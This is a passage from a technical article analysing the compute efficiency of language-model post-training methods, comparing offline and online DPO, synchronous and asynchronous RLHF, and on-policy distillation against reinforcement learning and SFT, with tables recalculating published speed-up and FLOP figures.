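
The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO also described these offline runs well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL distance. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the distance, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fit about as well. The fit therefore isn't evidence that offline methods behave like PPO in particular.

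Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, re-examined these curves in September 2026 and asked how the useful KL budget depends on the number of preference labels. In their model, the true rewards of different responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that stays within a KL distance of $K$ and learns from $M$ comparisons can improve the average reward by at most

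$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. As long as $K$ is the smaller term, more drift can bring more reward. Beyond that point, the labels contain too little information to support further gains, and additional drift risks exploiting errors in the reward model. The useful budget grows only with the logarithm of $M$. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles it and raises the possible gain by about 40%.

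The bound also helps explain why best-of-n is so KL-efficient. By the formula above, best-of-64 uses 3.17 nats, which allow a gain of at most $2.52\sigma$. With perfect selection, the best of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average about $2.34\sigma$ above the mean, or 93% of the maximum. PPO can gain little more than this at the same distance, and any drift unrelated to the reward reduces its gain.

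To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each reward model. For the smallest, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and one in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for the larger models with noise-free labels. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but the evidence favouring the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve over $\log M$ is weaker.

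They also tested a method that reweights responses from the starting model, but did not train any policies. PPO uses more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so $\log M$ isn't necessarily the right stopping distance for a PPO run.

The limit set by $M$ is the same for online and offline training if both use the same labels. Online training generates new responses, but the reward model that scores them was trained only on the original comparisons. If online training does better, it must use the same information more effectively.

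### Comparisons closer to equal compute

More recent studies match steps or scoring calls, which comes closer to matching compute than a KL budget does. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often the generator, the copy of the policy that writes the responses, received the latest weights. The generator kept its starting weights throughout in the offline version, updated after every step in the online version, and updated after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in the semi-online versions. They trained one set of models on mathematics problems with checked answers and another on user requests, with responses scored by an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

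| Method | Generator updated | Math500 (accuracy, %) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO trained on responses from the starting model and used the same source of rewards as online DPO. The description of the pipeline suggests that the trainer drew new responses at every step in the offline runs too. If so, offline and online DPO used the same number of rollouts and queries per step, and their FLOPs per step could differ only because of response length. Online DPO's 30-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 would then come from fresher responses rather than more compute. If the offline runs reused stored responses, they used less compute,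 and the comparison somewhat favours online DPO.

The lead was much smaller in mathematics, at 5 points, so testing only on questions with checked answers would have understated the benefit for open-ended requests. The lead on open-ended requests also depends on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge instead of an older version of GPT-4, online DPO led offline DPO by 22 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 12 on Arena-Hard.

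Semi-online DPO did about as well as online DPO. In mathematics, updating the generator only every 100 steps was enough, with an accuracy of 58.9%. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling does no harm. Less frequent updates could also save wallclock time without reducing FLOPs, because the generator can write many responses in parallel between updates. However, Lanchantin and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on held-out prompts, and the final scores don't show how long each version took to reach a given level.

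In one example from outside language modelling, the advantage of online training depended on the size of the budget. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) describes tuning protein structure models with a limited number of calls to an oracle, a program that scores each proposed structure. At the smallest budget, 100 calls, online DPO, which generates new samples during training, did about as well as offline DPO. With 1,000 calls, online DPO reached an average TM-score of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. TM-score measures how closely two structures match, and 1 is a perfect match. The test covered a single protein with five random seeds, and it matched the methods on oracle calls, not FLOPs.

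Some of the advantage of online training may come from its separate preference model, which a developer can also use offline. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) confirmed that three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO when both start from the same labelled pairs. They then trained a preference model on those pairs and used its probabilities as softer labels for offline training. If the preference model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of being better, the policy learns from that estimate as well as from the original all-or-nothing label.

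This method, DP3O, performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. Most of the time saved presumably comes from not having to generate and label new responses.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who also found that a separate preference model judges pairs more accurately than an offline policy does. In their experiments, however, policies that were better at judging pairs did not write better responses. Both findings can hold, because Zhang and colleagues improved the labels that the policy learned from, while Tang and colleagues measured the policy's own accuracy as a judge. But if better labels can replace most of the new responses, comparing plain offline DPO with online DPO overstates how much of the gain depends on generating responses during training. A fairer test would give offline DPO a preference model too, and count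 that model's training for both methods.

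## Synchronous against asynchronous RLHF

Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online runs suggest that a policy can learn well from responses that are several updates old. Asynchronous training uses this tolerance to save time. While some GPUs train on one batch of responses, others generate the next, so both groups spend less time idle. Each step still uses the same number of responses and about the same amount of arithmetic. If an asynchronous run needs as many steps as a synchronous one, it therefore saves wall-clock time and GPU-hours, but not samples or FLOPs.

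### Why GPUs sit idle

In a synchronous run, generation, scoring and training happen one after another, so training can't start until the last response in each batch is finished. At first every GPU works on many responses at once, but the short ones finish early. By the end, a few long responses keep a few GPUs partly busy while the rest are idle.

*Part II* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025), a report on Alibaba's training system ROLL Flash, cites measurements in which the rollout stage took over 70% of training time and the longest responses were more than 20 times the median length. More GPUs do little to shorten the wait for the longest responses, because the model generates each response one token at a time, and the speed of each token depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory.

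An asynchronous run splits the GPUs into a group that generates and a group that trains. In the simplest version, the generator produces the first batch with the starting weights. While the trainer trains on that batch, the generator produces a second one with the same weights. The trainer then sends its new weights to the generator and starts on the second batch, which is now one update out of date, as every later batch will be.

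If generating a batch takes $g$ seconds and training on it takes $t$, a synchronous step takes $g + t$ seconds and an asynchronous step takes as long as the slower of the two. On the same split of GPUs, the speed-up is

$$\frac{g+t}{\max(g,t)}$$

Overlapping generation with training speeds up RLHF by at most a factor of 2, reached when the two take equally long. A larger speed-up must come partly from something else, such as dividing the GPUs better, not waiting for the longest response, or taking fewer training steps.

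### What "40% faster" means

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest version of asynchronous training on human-preference tasks and mathematics. It used online DPO to train a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B and a 1-billion-parameter model for GSM8K, training each synchronously and asynchronously. The paper describes the asynchronous runs as about 40% faster for the chatbot and 70% faster for the mathematics model. Final performance was nearly the same. GPT-4o preferred each chatbot's responses to human-written ones 57.2% of the time, and the mathematics models solved 52.6% (asynchronous) and 52.2% (synchronous) of the test questions.

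"40% faster" can mean 40% less time, which is a 1.67-fold speed-up, or 40% more throughput, which saves only 29% of the time. The published times show which meaning applies:

| Run | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Speed-up | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, online DPO | 218 minutes | 129 minutes | 1.69 | 41% |
| Chatbot, online DPO (main results) | 230 (no unit) | 142 (no unit) | 1.62 | 38% |
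| Chatbot, online DPO (appendix) | 213 minutes | 154 minutes | 1.38 | 28% |
| Chatbot, PPO (appendix) | 507 minutes | 446 minutes | 1.14 | 12% |

The 70% for mathematics is a gain in throughput. For the chatbot, the exact figure is 38%, which the main results describe as time saved and the appendix describes as a gain in throughput. The step durations in the appendix add up to 209 minutes for the synchronous run and 151 minutes for the asynchronous run, a speed-up of 1.38 times. These durations better support the throughput reading, which means the asynchronous run took 28% less time.

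Asynchrony saved PPO 61 minutes and online DPO 59. The savings are similar because they come mostly from overlapping generation with training, and the two methods generate similar amounts of text. But PPO also has to train a critic, which makes its run much longer, so a similar saving is a smaller percentage of the total. The paper's caption for the PPO curves repeats the 38%, which doesn't match these times.

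Both sides of the chatbot comparison used eight H100 GPUs, and both sides of the mathematics comparison used four L40S GPUs. In each case, one GPU handled generation and the others handled training.

### One run in three units

The chatbot's step times allow a direct comparison of the units. In the synchronous run, one GPU generated for 21 seconds and then seven trained for 33, so a step took 54 seconds. In the asynchronous run, generation and training ran at the same time and slowed each other down, to 26 and 39 seconds respectively, so a step took 39 seconds. Each run had 233 steps.

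To calculate FLOPs, we assume that each of the run's 100,000 episodes is a single 250-token response, at $12N$ FLOPs per token. The last column adds a hypothetical run in which doubling the number of GPUs shortens the step only to 30 seconds.

| | Synchronous, 8 GPUs | Asynchronous, 8 GPUs | Asynchronous, 16 GPUs (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 210 minutes | 151 minutes | 117 minutes |
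| GPU-hours | 28.0 | 20.2 | 31.1 |
| FLOPs | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ |

When each run uses eight GPUs, asynchronous training reduces both time and GPU-hours by 28%. When the asynchronous run uses 16 GPUs and the synchronous run still uses eight, the asynchronous run finishes in little more than half the time but uses 11% more GPU-hours. All the runs use the same number of FLOPs, so a comparison in FLOPs would show no advantage for asynchronous training.

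The synchronous baseline also uses its GPUs for only 252 of the 432 GPU-seconds available in each step, or 58%. If all eight GPUs could share generation and training perfectly, a synchronous step would take 31.5 seconds, less than the asynchronous 39. No real system would quite manage this, because switching between the two stages takes time and memory, and long responses don't divide neatly among GPUs. Still, Noukhovitch and colleagues expect that well-optimized synchronous libraries would outperform their set-up. Their result shows that overlapping the two stages is faster than alternating them on separate GPUs, but not that asynchronous training is faster than the best synchronous system.

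Some of their other savings do reduce FLOPs. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, training took twice as long as generation, so the generating GPU was idle half the time. They used that time to generate four responses per prompt instead of two, and trained on the best and the worst. The clearer contrast let them halve the number of steps. The paper calls this run "250% faster", meaning 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous one. By the earlier formula for online DPO, each step takes a third more FLOPs, so halving the steps reduces the total by a third. The total number of responses stays the same, and the policy reaches the same win rate at a higher KL distance.

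Changing the training method can save more time than making it asynchronous. On GSM8K, switching from synchronous RLOO to synchronous online DPO cut the time from 385 minutes to 218, and making online DPO asynchronous cut it further to 129. Both methods generated four responses per prompt, but online DPO trained on only two of them. By the $2N$ rule, online DPO therefore takes $24N$ FLOPs per token position, compared with $40N$ for RLOO.

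### How old the responses can be

To measure how much stale data hurts performance, Noukhovitch and colleagues had a 410-million-parameter policy generate enough summaries for $N$ updates at a time, so the summaries were fresh for the first update and $N-1$ updates old by the last. They scored the results with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model.

PPO did best with $N = 1$ and nearly as well with $N = 2$, then got steadily worse up to $N = 64$. Plotted against KL distance, however, its win rate followed the same curve for all values of $N$, and stale data only slowed progress along it. A comparison at equal KL distance would therefore not have shown the problem, which was that PPO needed more steps when the data was stale.

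RLOO also lost much of its performance, even in a version with PPO's clipped ratio. Online DPO was the most robust method and the only one that learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Imitating the better of two responses was less robust, so Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that online DPO benefits from contrasting a good response with a bad one. But their RLOO runs also compared two responses per prompt, so contrast alone can't explain online DPO's robustness. Stale data hurt performance less with larger policies, but not with a larger reward model. With a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, even $N = 64$ came close to the best result.

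GRPO and similar methods can fail much more abruptly. To correct for stale data, they often multiply each response's contribution by an importance weight $w$, which is PPO's ratio $\rho$ multiplied over all the response's tokens. Small changes therefore add up. If the current policy makes every token just 1% more likely, a response of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about 21,000. In practice, increases and decreases partly cancel, but a few responses can still dominate the update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size of a batch:

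$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 7, 1, 1 and 1, it falls to 1.9, so training on them is about as reliable as training on two equally weighted responses, even though the trainer had to generate four.

In their experiments, the effective sample size collapsed shortly before training did. Capping the weights at 8 delayed the collapse of training longer than other established corrections did. Runs with this cap still collapsed when responses could be up to 10 updates old on competition mathematics, 12 on GSM8K, and 2 on a task with long responses and external tool calls. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth made the capped method more stable on competition mathematics, but it learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

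The proposed method, VCPO, keeps the cap and lowers the learning rate only when the effective sample size drops. It also uses a baseline that gives more weight to the responses with the greatest influence on the update. Training remained stable even with responses up to 128 updates old.

| Task | Maximum age in updates | Synchronous GPU-hours | VCPO GPU-hours | Speed-up | Accuracy, synchronous and VCPO |
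|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 143.2 | 89.6 | 1.60 | 38.4% and 41.9% |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 134.4 | 92.8 | 1.45 | 72.0% and 71.6% |
| AIME 2025 with tools | 2 | 420.2 | 168.9 | 2.49 | 26.7% and 27.8% |

The widely quoted 2.5-times speed-up applies only to the tool-use task. The VCPO run also needed fewer steps on that task, 220 against 300, so each step was only about 1.8 times as fast. Both runs seem to have used four GPUs, since the paper also reports 105 and 42 hours of elapsed time. The step counts are less certain than the time per step, because AIME has only 30 questions and the final scores differ by about a third of one question.

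How much staleness plain GRPO can tolerate depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, without any correction for stale data. They varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between deliveries of new weights to the generator. Both models gave the same results:

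| Learning rate | $S = 8$ | $S = 16$ | $S = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | collapse at 32 updates | collapse at 32 | collapse at 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | collapse at 64 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | stable | collapse at 160 | collapse at 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | stable | stable | collapse at 320 |

Every run with $S\eta$ up to $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. Doubling the interval $S$ therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate $\eta$ to keep training stable. Among unstable runs, a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse, so a short test can make an unstable configuration look efficient. The collapse times are approximate, because the researchers could detect a collapse only when new weights reached the generator, and most configurations had a single seed. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen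 model collapsed later at the same learning rates, so the time to collapse must be measured again for each set-up.

These results rule out a universal limit on the age of responses. With the chatbot's speed-up of 1.38, asynchronous online DPO would lose its advantage if it needed 38% more steps, and PPO would lose its advantage with 14% more. If halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps, doubling $S$ saves time only if it also makes each step more than twice as fast, which is unlikely once the GPUs are already busy. In the mathematics and reasoning runs by Huang and colleagues, allowing responses more than 10 updates old brought no further speed-up, and Lu and colleagues found that a small permitted lag often gave nearly the maximum speed-up. In October, *COPC* (2026) and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) both proposed new methods for handling stale data.

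### Why a speed-up may not transfer

Lu and colleagues derive upper bounds on the time per step that show what the gain depends on. Let $W$ be the average work of generation and training, spread over all GPUs, and $L$ the time needed for the longest response. If responses may be up to $\alpha$ updates old and the GPUs are divided optimally,

$$T_{\text{sync}} \le W + L \qquad T_{\text{async}} \le W + \frac{L}{\alpha+1}$$

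Asynchrony reduces only the second term. Adding GPUs reduces $W$ but leaves $L$ unchanged, so waiting takes up a larger share of each synchronous step. The invented figures below show the ratio of the two bounds, which is only a guide to the real speed-up.

| Set-up (invented figures) | $W$ | $L$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 3$ | $\alpha = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 s | 60 s | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.82 |
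| Four times as many GPUs | 15 s | 60 s | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.57 |
| Much shorter longest response | 60 s | 15 s | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.22 |

The same algorithm could therefore be 18% faster in one laboratory and 2.5 times as fast in another. Using equal numbers of GPUs for synchronous and asynchronous training, ROLL Flash measured speed-ups of up to 2.24x on tasks with checked answers. On tasks where the model acts in an environment, the speed-ups were 2.72x in a simulated household and 1.81x in software engineering.

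*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports several speed-ups for a single system. The system, from the Chinese company Meituan, keeps several versions of the policy running at once. Each response is finished by the version that started it, and training begins as soon as enough responses are ready. Compared with synchronous training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the rollout stage was up to 8.2 times as fast, but the whole step was only 1.93 times as fast. Throughput was 1.65 times as high on 64 GPUs and 2.12 times as high on 128. Compared with the synchronous mode of Slime, another framework, throughput was 2.6 times as high.

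DORA used its GPUs less efficiently at 128 than at 64, even though its speedup over the synchronous system was larger. Doubling the number of GPUs raised its throughput by 46%, from 23,327 to 34,135 tokens per second, so it needed about 37% more GPU-hours per token. The synchronous system lost even more efficiency. Its throughput, calculated from the two speedup ratios, rose by only about 14%, which increased DORA's relative advantage.

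DORA trained on responses up to three updates old, and its training reward closely followed the synchronous run's over 100 steps. A simpler asynchronous system with a lag of one step ended with a lower reward, although Noukhovitch and colleagues had found no loss at the same lag. The age of the responses evidently doesn't determine the outcome by itself. DORA's comparison also measured training reward on mathematics, whereas the chatbot experiment measured a judge's preferences after online DPO.

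Software can matter as much as the algorithm. In a test by Noukhovitch and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter model, the generation library vLLM was 12 times as fast as Transformers, a common training library. Their synchronous summarisation runs generated text with Transformers while the asynchronous ones used vLLM, so part of the reported 25% gain at 2.8 billion parameters comes from software. In their chatbot run, the asynchronous speed-up was 1.38, but it would have been about 1.64 without software overheads. When Hu and colleagues switched off the part of DORA that redistributes work between GPUs, rollouts on a 560-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as long as in the synchronous system.

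Hardware can affect learning as well as speed. Generation and training software may compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, so even fresh responses can look off-policy. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this mismatch is larger on older Ampere GPUs and can make even synchronous runs collapse. They deliberately ran their GSM8K tests on these GPUs, so the collapse at a lag of 12 is a worst case.

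Most of the larger speed-ups come from mathematics and tool use, where responses run to many thousands of tokens. The chatbot's responses averaged about 290 tokens, with a limit of 1,024, so there was less waiting to remove. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) also tested preference tuning, but for ordinary chat responses the chatbot's speed-up factor of 1.38 is a better starting estimate than the factors above 2.

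## On-policy distillation against reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Asynchronous training shortens the wait for each response, but each response still provides very little feedback, usually a single reward or a comparison with another response. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The policy, called the student, generates its own responses as in reinforcement learning, and a second language model, the teacher, scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The student may then need far fewer responses, but the teacher has to process every token and must itself be trained first. Reported efficiency gains range from 9-fold to 100-fold, and much of that variation depends on whether the comparison includes the compute used to run and train the teacher.

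### How the teacher scores each token

The advantage of token $y_t$ is the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the advantage is −2.3 and the trainer makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 80%, the advantage is about +0.5. Averaged over the student's own responses, the advantage is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, so the trainer pulls the student towards the teacher. SFT on responses the teacher wrote minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's responses, so the student never gets feedback on its own mistakes.

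Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, count $10N_s$ FLOPs per token for GRPO with checked answers, where $N_s$ is the size of the student. Distillation adds one forward pass through a teacher of size $N_t$, so

$$\frac{c_{\text{distillation}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}} = 1 + \frac{N_t}{5N_s}$$

On-policy distillation uses 20% more compute per token than reinforcement learning when the teacher is the same size as the student. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, each token takes 4.8 times as much compute, so distillation uses less compute overall only if it needs under 21% as many tokens. The difference is smaller when the comparison is with RLHF, because a reward model also has to process every response.

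### Nine, eighteen or thirty times cheaper

The best-known efficiency figures come from *On-Policy Distillation*, which Thinking Machines Lab published in October 2025. Its student model, Qwen3-8B-Base, reached 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts with responses written by the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B. From that checkpoint, on-policy distillation reached 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four responses each. The alternative was to continue SFT up to 2 million prompts.

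| | AIME 2024 | Teacher FLOPs | Student FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts | 60% | $8.5 \times 10^{20}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| SFT on 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ |

On-policy distillation takes $1.66 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs in total. If the teacher's responses for SFT already exist and the FLOPs used to generate them are not counted, SFT takes $1.5 \times 10^{21}$, or 9 times as many. Counting those FLOPs raises the SFT total to $4.9 \times 10^{21}$, or 30 times as many as on-policy distillation. The ratio falls between 9 and 30 when several training runs use the same SFT dataset. With five runs, each is assigned a fifth of the teacher's FLOPs and the ratio is 13.

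A third figure, 18, is the company's estimate of the saving in GPU-hours. The ratio of student FLOPs alone is the same ($1.5 \times 10^{21}$ against $8.2 \times 10^{19}$), so the estimate includes almost no GPU-hours for the teacher's scoring. Thinking Machines Lab argues that scoring is easy to run in parallel, and measurements in *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026) support this. In mathematics, the paper used teachers between four and five times the size of their students. By the $2N$ rule, such a teacher does about half of the arithmetic, but it took only 8% of each step's time. In a visual reasoning task with shorter responses, its share rose to 22%. But a teacher with its own GPUs uses GPU-hours even when idle.

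Thinking Machines Lab extrapolated the figure of 2 million prompts for SFT from smaller runs by extending a trend in which the score rises by a constant amount each time the number of prompts doubles. It warns that the trend might stall. The ratios are sensitive to small errors in this extrapolation because each additional point takes more prompts than the last. On the same trend, reaching 68% would take about 1.45 million prompts, and reaching 72% about 2.76 million. An error of two points in either direction, which is less than one question on a 30-question test, would therefore turn the 9-fold saving into a 6-fold or a 13-fold one.

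The 30-fold figure also depends on the length of the teacher's responses. By the $2N$ rule, the teacher FLOPs for SFT imply about 33,000 generated tokens per prompt, while the student FLOPs imply training on about 20,000. Cutting off long responses before training could explain the difference. If the teacher had generated only 20,000 tokens per prompt, the ratio would be about 21.

The table overstates the compute used by the teacher in distillation. It assumes a model with 32 billion parameters, but the actual run used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Counting the smaller model's compute instead raises the saving from 9-fold to about 15-fold.

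### What happens when the starting run counts

Both routes to 70% begin with the same SFT run on 400,000 prompts, which none of the published ratios appears to include. The row for 2 million prompts lists four times the FLOPs of the first row for both teacher and student. That matches the 1.6 million additional prompts, whereas the full run would require five times the FLOPs. Adding the first row's FLOPs to both routes gives the compute needed to reach 70% from the base model. Thinking Machines Lab does not report the values in the right-hand column below, which are recalculated this way from the published figures.

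| What counts | SFT against distillation, from the 400,000-prompt checkpoint | SFT against distillation, from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher scoring, SFT data free | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Student only | 18 | 4.1 |
| Student and all teacher work | 30 | 4.4 |

No improvement to distillation could raise the right-hand figures above 5, because even if distillation took no compute, the student would first need a fifth of the SFT prompts. Most of the compute in the distillation route goes into SFT, which takes $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs if the data is free and $1.23 \times 10^{21}$ if it is not.

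The same calculation shrinks a similar result in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), where teacher and student come from different model families. The paper compares two ways of raising a Llama model from a 400,000-example SFT checkpoint to 44.4% on AIME 2024. More SFT would take an estimated 482,000 examples and $1.17 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, while on-policy distillation took 20,000 samples and $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, a 24-fold saving. If each of the first 400,000 examples took as much compute as each later one, including them reduces the saving to about 2-fold.

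Leaving out a shared run is legitimate when a developer already has the checkpoint, or would train it anyway, and is only choosing how to continue. Including the run changes the ratio between the methods but not the number of FLOPs saved, which is about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ in the Thinking Machines Lab case when the compute for producing the data is excluded. The omission misleads when the claim is about the total compute for a finished model, or when the rival method could have started without the shared run. Reinforcement learning often starts directly from a base model, so a comparison that leaves the SFT checkpoint out of both totals may hide compute that only distillation needs.

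### Fewer steps with a teacher from the rival method

In a second experiment, Thinking Machines Lab compared distillation with reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the resulting model as the teacher and distilled it into the original base model. The student matched the teacher in under 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The company reports that distillation was 7 to 10 times more efficient measured in steps, but 50 to 100 times more efficient measured in compute.

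For both figures to hold, a distillation step must use roughly 7 to 10 times less compute than a reinforcement learning step. Thinking Machines Lab gives two reasons why it uses less. Reinforcement learning has to train on responses about as long as those in the evaluation, because an unfinished response loses its reward, while distillation can learn from a response that stops halfway. Distillation also works with smaller batches, because the teacher scores every token of each response. The company doesn't publish a breakdown of the savings, but responses a third as long and batches a third as large would be enough. Together they would reduce the tokens 9-fold, and the FLOPs about 7-fold after adding the teacher's forward pass.

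However, the teacher came from the same reinforcement learning run that distillation appears to beat. Counting that run, reinforcement learning followed by distillation takes 1% to 2% more compute than reinforcement learning alone and produces a model the developer already had.

Liu and colleagues repeated this design with a 4-billion-parameter student and GRPO. Distillation recovered the accuracy of the student's own GRPO checkpoint with 50 times fewer FLOPs, again without counting the GRPO run. Distillation generated one response per prompt, while GRPO generated eight. When both generated eight, distillation used 6 times fewer FLOPs, so the group size accounts for the remaining factor of about 8. Being able to learn from one response per prompt is still a real advantage of distillation, because GRPO can't do so.

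To make such a teacher, Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on competitive programming with reinforcement learning. This raised its score from 7.10 to 14.65 out of 100 and took an estimated 1,243 GPU-hours. Distilling the result into a fresh copy of the original model took about 57 GPU-hours and gave an average score of 13.55, while the reinforcement learning run had reached 10.17 at a similar number of training tokens. By Ma's figures, distillation uses far less compute than reinforcement learning if the teacher already exists, but slightly more if the teacher has to be trained just for this purpose.

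Using teachers trained with reinforcement learning makes sense when one student can combine several of them. Liu and colleagues trained separate GRPO specialists in mathematics and code and distilled both into one model. Distillation added only 5.2% to the specialists' FLOPs, and the whole process, including training the specialists, matched the accuracy of GRPO on the combined data while using 42% fewer FLOPs. With four fields, distillation added 8.0%. This comparison is stronger evidence for distillation than the 50-fold figure because it includes the compute used to train every teacher.

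Teacher preparation can also reverse the ranking of two distillation methods. *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) tested 1.7-billion-parameter students in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for school science tasks. Its method, GC-OPD, uses an existing teacher, and its preparation time goes to collecting example runs. The alternative first trains a teacher with GRPO.

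| GPU-hours | Preparation | Student training | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC-OPD | 212 | 69 | 281 | 46.2% |
| GRPO-trained teacher, plain distillation | 1,169 | 47 | 1,217 | 38.7% |

GC-OPD takes 46% more GPU-hours when only student training is counted, but less than a quarter as many in total. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports compute only for the student, explicitly excluding the reinforcement learning that prepares the teacher. Its method, Prep-OPD, used 16.4 GPU-hours, compared with 18.8 for its closest rival. Unless the rival's teacher needed similar preparation, Prep-OPD would lose that lead if preparing its teacher took more than 2.4 GPU-hours.

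### What Qwen3's tenfold saving leaves out

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains the figures that inspired Thinking Machines Lab's work. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and on-policy distillation took 1,800.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.8% | not reported |
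| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning in both competitions with a tenth of the GPU-hours, so it ranks ahead at this stage of training. Both methods started from a checkpoint that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on teacher-written responses, and the table leaves the GPU-hours for that stage blank. Counting that stage toward both methods would reduce the ratio of reinforcement learning to distillation GPU-hours from 10 to 5 if it took 2,230 GPU-hours, and to 2 if it took 14,320.

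The training of the teacher is missing as well. Each distilled student saves 16,120 GPU-hours, so if $T$ is the cost of training the teacher and $k$ the number of students that learn from it, distillation is cheaper overall when

$$\frac{T}{k} < 16{,}120 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

A developer can reasonably set $T$ to zero if it would train a large flagship model anyway and distils it into a family of smaller ones, but not if it trains a teacher for a single student.

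In the report, only distillation raised pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct. It rose from 90.0% to 93.3% in one competition and from 83.3% to 86.7% in the other, a gain of one question out of 30 in each. A later study, *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), found in experiments with small models that distillation made correct answers more frequent without increasing the number of problems the student could solve at all.

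Thinking Machines Lab's table lists Qwen's reinforcement learning run at "≈1×" compute efficiency, meaning it took about as much compute as SFT on 2 million prompts. That equivalence is doubtful. If the SFT run's $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs were spread over the 17,920 GPU-hours of Qwen's run, each GPU would average 23 teraFLOPs per second, about 2% of an H100's peak speed. SFT normally runs many times faster, so it would probably take far fewer GPU-hours than Qwen's reinforcement learning. A ratio calculated from one method's FLOPs and the other's GPU-hours depends mostly on the assumed GPU speed.

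### Scoring the responses in advance

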